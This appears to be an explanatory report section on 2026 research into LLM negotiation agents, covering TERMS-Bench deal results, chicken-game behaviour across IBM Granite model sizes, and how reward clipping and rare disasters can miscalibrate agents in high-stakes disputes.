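*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model haggles over a price with a program. The researchers know the program's private limit, urgency and attitude, so they can calculate the best possible play and see where a model falls short. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price could suit both sides.

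When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95 per cent of the time, but the terms they got differed widely. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent and took 52 per cent of the gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent and took 69 per cent. A simple rule that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance in each offer took 39 per cent, twice as much as GPT-4o mini. Only one model ever made a deal when none could suit both sides, and it did so about once in 600 negotiations.

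Every model got worse terms when the program's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they gave none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle. They also gave models the correct probabilities for the program's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's play and the best possible play, and 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so an agent can estimate well whether its opponent will yield and still fail to act on that estimate.

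In TERMS-Bench, both sides get 0 if bargaining breaks down. The benchmark can therefore identify an agent that concedes too much, but not one that would hold out even if doing so led to a ruinous conflict.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on five games, including chicken. Each pair of models played 300 single-round games. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters chose to dare in 96 per cent of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never did. Those two versions scored about 87 out of 100, the highest in the group, and the 8-billion version scored about 70. A developer who replaces one version of a model with another may therefore get a completely different bargaining strategy.

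Agents that always yield scored highest. They did well partly because each game lasted one round and no opponent could learn their policy. An opponent that knew their policy would dare every time. Mammadli and colleagues also note that average scores do not capture the risk of catastrophic losses, and they suggest letting users set how much risk a system should accept when it chooses a model. Their analysis suggests that comparisons need about 150 runs to become stable, far more than most simulated crises have had.

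A direct test of calibration would vary one number at a time past the point where the right choice changes. In the second dispute, for example, refusing is better while a stoppage costs less than 100, and paying is better above that. The test would raise the cost in steps and record where the agent starts to pay. An agent that switches at 120 is slightly too firm, while one that switches at 1,000 is far too firm. Repeating the test for the size of the demand, the opponent's chance of yielding and the number of later demands would show which of the four factors the agent neglects.

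### From small games to serious disputes

Some bargaining skills carry over to new settings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with data from Amazon, the ranking of 11 models stayed almost the same. After imitation training, Bergemann and colleagues' models took similar shares of the gains on cheap and expensive products, even against opponents that were not used in training. But in all of these negotiations, the worst result was a bad price.

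Moving to disputes in which a breakdown does serious damage is a bigger step. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, warns against using its simplified setting to predict or recommend real policy. Piche and colleagues found that their models' behaviour could depend even on the required answer format. In simulated crises, a known deadline was enough to make restrained models aggressive.

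Limiting the size of rewards, a common training technique, could make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so a loss of 10 counted the same as a loss of 1. Suppose a crash in chicken is worth −25, but training counts it as −10. The agent then learns the 80 per cent threshold from the earlier example instead of the 90 per cent it needs. Against an opponent that is 85 per cent likely to yield, the agent will stand firm and average 3.05, although yielding would average 4.55.

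Training can also miss rare disasters. If one conflict in 1,000 causes a loss of 50,000, that risk alone adds 50 to the average loss per conflict. An agent that experiences 500 conflicts in training has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the disaster, and will then greatly underestimate the risk of holding out. Developers could instead state the possible loss and its probability in each training scenario, and reward the agent for choosing the option with the better average result, whatever happened in that run. They could then test it on losses far outside the training range, such as 5,000 when the largest loss in training was 500.

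In a real dispute, the agent has to estimate these numbers while its opponent tries to appear less likely to yield than it is. A developer could check the estimates by having the agent advise on real disputes that people still decide, and comparing its forecasts with what happens. Forecasts about whether an opponent is bluffing would be easier to check when people refuse the demand, because those who pay usually never find out.
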